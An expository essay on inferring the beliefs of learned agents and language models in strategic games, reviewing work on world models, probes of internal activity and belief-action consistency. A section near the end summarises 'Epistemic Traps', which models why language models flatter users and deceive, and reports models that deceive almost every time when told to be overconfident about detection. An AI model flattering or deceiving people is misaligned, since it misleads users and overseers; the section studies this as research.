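If we know only that an agent always cooperates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, we can't tell whether its beliefs satisfy the independence condition. It may be maximizing its own payoff and expecting the opponent to match its move, which violates the condition. Or it may be maximizing the players' total payoff, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. This second explanation is compatible with the condition. If the opponent cooperates with probability p whatever the agent does, cooperating yields an expected total of 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p and defecting yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so cooperating is better by 1 for any p.

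Even if we assume the independence condition, we can't infer an agent's conjecture from its choice without knowing its payoffs. In Ann and Bob's coordination game, an agent in Ann's place that plays u to maximize its expected payoff must give l a probability of at least 1/4. If its payoffs for the two successful outcomes were swapped, to 1 and 3, that probability would have to be at least 3/4. The agent might also play u out of habit, with no conjecture about Bob.

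We can learn more by giving the agent many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step tasks, an observer can work out from its policy how its environment behaves. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals and sees which one it pursues.

Suppose the environment includes an opponent who answers cooperation with cooperation 70 per cent of the time. We tell the agent to cooperate ten times, but first to press one of two buttons. With the left button, the agent succeeds if the opponent cooperates more than k times, and with the right, it succeeds if he cooperates k times or fewer. A capable agent will press left when k is 6 or less and right when k is 7 or more. We can estimate from where it switches that the opponent cooperates about seven times in ten, without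 watching him play.

Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ the observer's estimate of it. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 1/2 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.14. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem, but the average error still fell as the agents learnt to handle longer goals.

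To apply the theorem to a game, we have to treat the opponent as part of the environment, which the theorem assumes is stationary and fully visible to the agent. The opponent must therefore follow a fixed rule, and the agent must be able to see everything his choice depends on. An agent that can achieve many goals against such an opponent must have a policy that reflects how he responds to its moves, including moves it rarely makes. The theorem doesn't cover an opponent who learns or holds hidden cards, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part.

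A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for every such goal whatever the probabilities are, so no observer could recover them from it. An agent trained only on one-shot games is closer to this agent than to the versatile one. The theorems concern only what information the policy contains, not whether the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

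Economists have long had another way to infer beliefs from choices. Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among all possible acts meet certain conditions, a unique set of probabilities and utilities accounts for them. But Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to fit probabilities and utilities to an agent that acts at random, and we could infer nothing from these about what it had learnt.

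### Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent has an internal model of the world and chooses whatever is best according to that model. It defines a belief as any probability statement that follows from the model. The model only has to account for the agent's behaviour, and need not correspond to a particular part of the network. The paper then examines how well an observer who has seen the agent in one environment can predict its choices in another.

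In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. It has learnt exactly how well each treatment works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the healthy level. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that fit everything the AI has seen but imply different chances of a good outcome for the new patients:

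| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 4/5 | 2/5 |

The models differ only in what they predict would happen to people with unhealthy blood pressure if the drug corrected it, which nobody has observed. An AI could believe, consistently with the data, that treatment 2 is better for the new patients by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

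Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice, mainly when the new situation resembles one that was common in training. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed in an unknown way, the observer can't rule out any choice.

The same difficulty arises if we move an agent from opponents who can't detect a switch of strategy to opponents who might. Its record against the first group is compatible with many beliefs about how the second group would react. It may have satisfied the independence condition in training only because its opponents had no way to respond.

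### Do language models act on what they say?

We can ask a language model to predict its opponent's move, then check whether its own move is a best response to that prediction. The result depends on how we interpret the prediction. Suppose a model in Ann's position answers that Bob will probably play r. If we treat this as a point belief, her best response is d. But if "probably" means 0.6, the expected payoff is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for u and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for d, so her best response is u. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a scoring rule that covers both cases. When a model mentions several possible moves, the rule turns phrases such as "probably" into weights and checks whether the model's action has the highest expected payoff under them.

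A move can also match the stated belief by accident. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families played five games with hidden information. A random action would be a best response about half the time in some of these games but only 12 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice, so we have to compare the models' results with chance. In the cases where a model's action usually depended on the situation, Qwen's actions matched its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often (in only four test conditions), and OLMo's 4 points less often.

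The models' beliefs were also inaccurate. On a scale from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for complete disagreement, they were between 0.25 and 0.29 away from the beliefs a player would have in equilibrium. Beliefs that gave every possibility the same probability would have been 0.34 or 0.35 away. The question about beliefs included an instruction to assume that the opponent was unexploitable, but the request for a move didn't describe the opponent. Some of the mismatches may therefore have arisen because a model assumed different opponents in its two answers.

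Models can also play well with the wrong belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses a probe, a separate predictor, to track how a model represents its opponent while it reasons, instead of asking the model for its belief. Against an opponent who moved at random, the model identified the opponent's strategy only 26 per cent of the time but chose the optimal action 87 per cent of the time. It could do this because defecting is the best reply to a random opponent and also a cautious choice against an unknown one. The belief mattered more against tit-for-tat. The model was wrong about the opponent in almost half of the rounds, but it learnt to cooperate when it was right.

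### Beliefs inside the network

A model's answer may not reflect all the information it uses to choose a move. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, therefore compared three models' answers with information read from their internal activity. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. To read this information, they trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a fact about the game from the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a move.

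In one experiment, the models played 800 repeated games with two actions per player. The opponent chose each move with the same probabilities throughout. The probes estimated these probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked. The probes did better in four out of five of the experiment's tasks, which also included a form of poker and a game of hidden identities.

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the models would have earned by playing a best response to the probabilities that the probes found. In about 95 per cent of games, this was more than the models earned. Llama's own play closed only 34 per cent of the gap between random play and the best possible result, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96 per cent of the rest. The models also failed to make full use of the beliefs they stated.

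It is less clear that the probes found a belief about the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues trained them on the opponent's true strategy, so the probes show what information is available in the network, whether or not the model uses it. The researchers also tried predicting the strategy directly from the history of moves, with the same kind of simple formula. This worked almost as well as the probes, because the best estimate of a fixed strategy is close to a tally of past moves. The network may therefore have kept a record of the opponent's moves without forming an expectation about the next one. For more complicated facts, such as the game's equilibrium, the direct method failed and the probes succeeded, so the network must have done part of the computation.

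To test whether the models used this information, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity in the direction that the probes associated with a different opponent. In about 70 per cent of 300 trials of the two-action games, the model's play moved closer to how it would play against that opponent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was no better than chance. So the information affects the models' choices only weakly.

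The instructions make the 95 per cent figure harder to interpret. They included a statement that players might adapt their strategies during the game, although this opponent never did. A model that accepted this statement had reason to doubt that the opponent's strategy was fixed, and so not to treat past frequencies as a guide to the next move. It would still have earned less than it could have, but because it was wrong about whether the opponent's strategy was fixed, not because it failed to act on its beliefs.

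In some games, only a failure to maximize can explain a model's choice. In Sobotka and colleagues' example game, action B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 and action A earns it 4.2 or 4.4, depending on the opponent's move. B earns more whatever the opponent does, so a model that plays A for its immediate payoff is making a mistake regardless of what it believes about the opponent's next move.

Newer models may be better at using a belief once they have it. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7 per cent of the decisions examined when it had to work out the opponent's behaviour itself, and in 96.3 per cent when it was given the correct probabilities, so its main difficulty was forming the belief. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded beliefs into their models' instructions, the models' actions changed a lot but their payoffs didn't consistently rise. The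 studies used different games and different kinds of belief, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to progress between models. *Beyond Successful Play* also found that predicting an opponent and reporting beliefs were separate skills in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and that training it to report beliefs didn't reliably improve its predictions.

### Does the prediction change with the model's own move?

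These consistency checks use one stated belief to evaluate all of the model's possible actions, so they assume the independence condition and can't show whether a model satisfies it.

Suppose a model says that its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and then cooperates. The usual check applies the same probabilities to both moves, so it counts this as inconsistent, since defecting is worth 2 and cooperating only 1. But the model might have given different probabilities if we had asked about each move separately. Suppose it gives the opponent a 0.8 chance of cooperating if the model cooperates, and 0.2 if the model defects. It then expects 1.6 from cooperating and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 from defecting, so cooperating is consistent with its beliefs, and its first answer was the average of 0.8 and 0.2.

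The direct test is to ask the model for two predictions about the opponent in the same situation, changing only the model's own hypothetical move. *Instrumenting Failure* comes close, because it asks for a belief and an action separately. But its question about beliefs never mentions the action, so the answer can't show whether the prediction depends on the action. Sobotka and colleagues likewise ask for a prediction about the opponent based only on the history.

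In such a test, whether the two answers should differ depends on what we tell the model about the opponent:

| Opponent | Should the prediction of his move change with the model's own move? |
|---|---|
| A stranger who moves at the same time | No, unless the model has some reason to expect a connection |
| Someone who sees the model's move first | Yes, if his fixed strategy is to respond to it |
| A copy of the same model, moving at the same time | Yes if the model treats its move as evidence, no if it considers only what its move would cause |

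The wording of the question matters most in the last case, where the opponent is a copy of the model. "If you learn that you have cooperated, how likely is the copy to cooperate?" is about evidence, while "If you were to switch to defecting, would the copy's move change?" is about causes. A model can answer, without contradicting itself, that the copy is likely to cooperate if the model has cooperated, but that switching to defecting would not change the copy's move. We would also have to look at the model's choices to find out which of these beliefs it uses.

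We would need to ask each question in several wordings, because a model's answers may vary by more than the difference we are looking for. A small difference also wouldn't change its choice in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is better only if the two probabilities differ by more than one half. We could lower this threshold by changing the payoffs. If a lone defector got 2.2 instead of 3, and two defectors got 0.2 each instead of 1, defecting would be worth only 0.2 more than cooperating, whichever move the opponent made. A selfish model would then do better to cooperate if the probabilities differed by more than 0.1. If the model switched from defecting to cooperating at about the threshold its two answers implied, this would be good evidence that it used them.

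### Epistemic traps

If a learned agent does have beliefs, the ones it can form may not include the truth. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this idea to explain why language models flatter users, make up facts and deceive. They adapt a theory by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo in which an agent keeps whichever of its possible beliefs best fits the results of its own actions, and then does what is best according to that belief.

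In their model of flattery, an agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. It seeks approval, but it can only consider possibilities in which the approval rates for agreeing and correcting add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the true rates are 60 per cent for agreeing and 80 per cent for correcting. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval, concludes that correcting would get 40 per cent, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects sees 80 per cent, concludes that agreeing would get 20 per cent, and keeps correcting.

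This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium but is harder to escape. The player who stayed out of the market would have discovered her mistake by entering. If Xu and colleagues' agent corrects the user one time in ten, the estimate of approval for agreeing that best fits its experience is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so it still prefers to agree. It would have to correct the user more than a quarter of the time before its belief favored correcting. An agent with separate estimates for the two actions would learn from enough attempts that correcting is better.

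Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last in this model if correcting gets more than 50 per cent approval and agreeing gets less than 50 per cent. Either behaviour can last if both get more than 50 per cent. The agent keeps switching if both get less, because whichever behaviour it is using makes the other look better.

Their model of deception gives the agent 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for being caught. The expected payoff of deception is 100 − 200θ, where θ is the probability of being caught, so honesty is better when θ is above 0.45. An agent that can't believe θ is above 0.45 will keep deceiving however often it is caught, and one that can't believe θ is below 0.45 will always be honest. If an agent can believe values on both sides of 0.45 and the true risk is high, it can settle on honesty, but deception also remains possible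 because an honest agent never learns the risk.

An agent's beliefs about an opponent could trap it in the same way. Suppose the player outside the market could never give sharing a probability above 0.4. Even if she entered a hundred times and her opponent shared every time, she would expect at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from entering again, so she would stay out and take the safe 1.

The theorems follow from these assumptions, but they describe one agent in an environment whose rules don't change, so they don't cover an opponent who adapts. They also don't show that any language model has beliefs restricted in this way, which is a question for experiments.

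Xu and colleagues tested models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, in more than 30,000 trials. The models didn't learn through training, but chose an action 50 times in a row with the results of the last ten choices included in their instructions. In the flattery experiment, the models were reliably honest where the theory predicts it, and they switched most often when both actions had low approval rates. But an agent would also switch often in that case if it followed the much simpler rule of repeating an action after approval and changing it after disapproval, which requires no beliefs about approval rates.

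In the deception experiment, Xu and colleagues set the range of beliefs through instructions. Models told to be overconfident about the risk deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught, while models told to be pessimistic almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. This shows that instructions about risk can outweigh a short record of results, but not that ordinary training produces such fixed beliefs or that they are why deployed models deceive. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what an agent is able to believe as well as what it is rewarded for. To do this, developers would need a more reliable way to restrict a network's beliefs than instructions, and a way to check that it had worked.

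### Is belief a useful description?

Bellot and colleagues borrow their reason for ascribing beliefs from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps us predict what the bear will do if the climate changes, whatever is happening in its brain. By this standard, a learned agent has a conjecture about its opponent if ascribing one lets us predict choices we haven't yet seen.

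We could test this with Ann's coordination game. Suppose an agent in her place says that Bob will play l with probability 0.3. It should play u when the prize for meeting at u and l is above 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and d when the prize is lower. If it switches near this point, and its other stated probabilities predict its other switches, we have good reason to say that it believes what it says. GPT-5.4 nearly always chose correctly when it had the right probabilities, which suggests that some models would do well on such a test.

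Critics can reply that the usual signs of belief often conflict in these systems. In Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, a model's statement, internal activity and move could each imply a different conjecture about the same opponent at the same moment. If we call the probabilities decoded from its internal activity its belief, we have to say that it often fails to act on that belief, but if we infer the belief from its moves, we may have to say that it doesn't know what it believes. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" to mean information about the game that would be enough to play well, and note that this may not be what philosophers mean by it.

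The models also tended to favour one action letter over the other. If an agent plays u when u is labelled A and d when d is labelled A, we can predict its next move from its favourite letter but not from a conjecture about Bob. Other agents, or the same agent in games where the labels matter less, may still choose as we would expect from a conjecture. To say that such an agent holds its opponent's strategy fixed, we would also need to know that the same conjecture accounts for how it values each of its moves.
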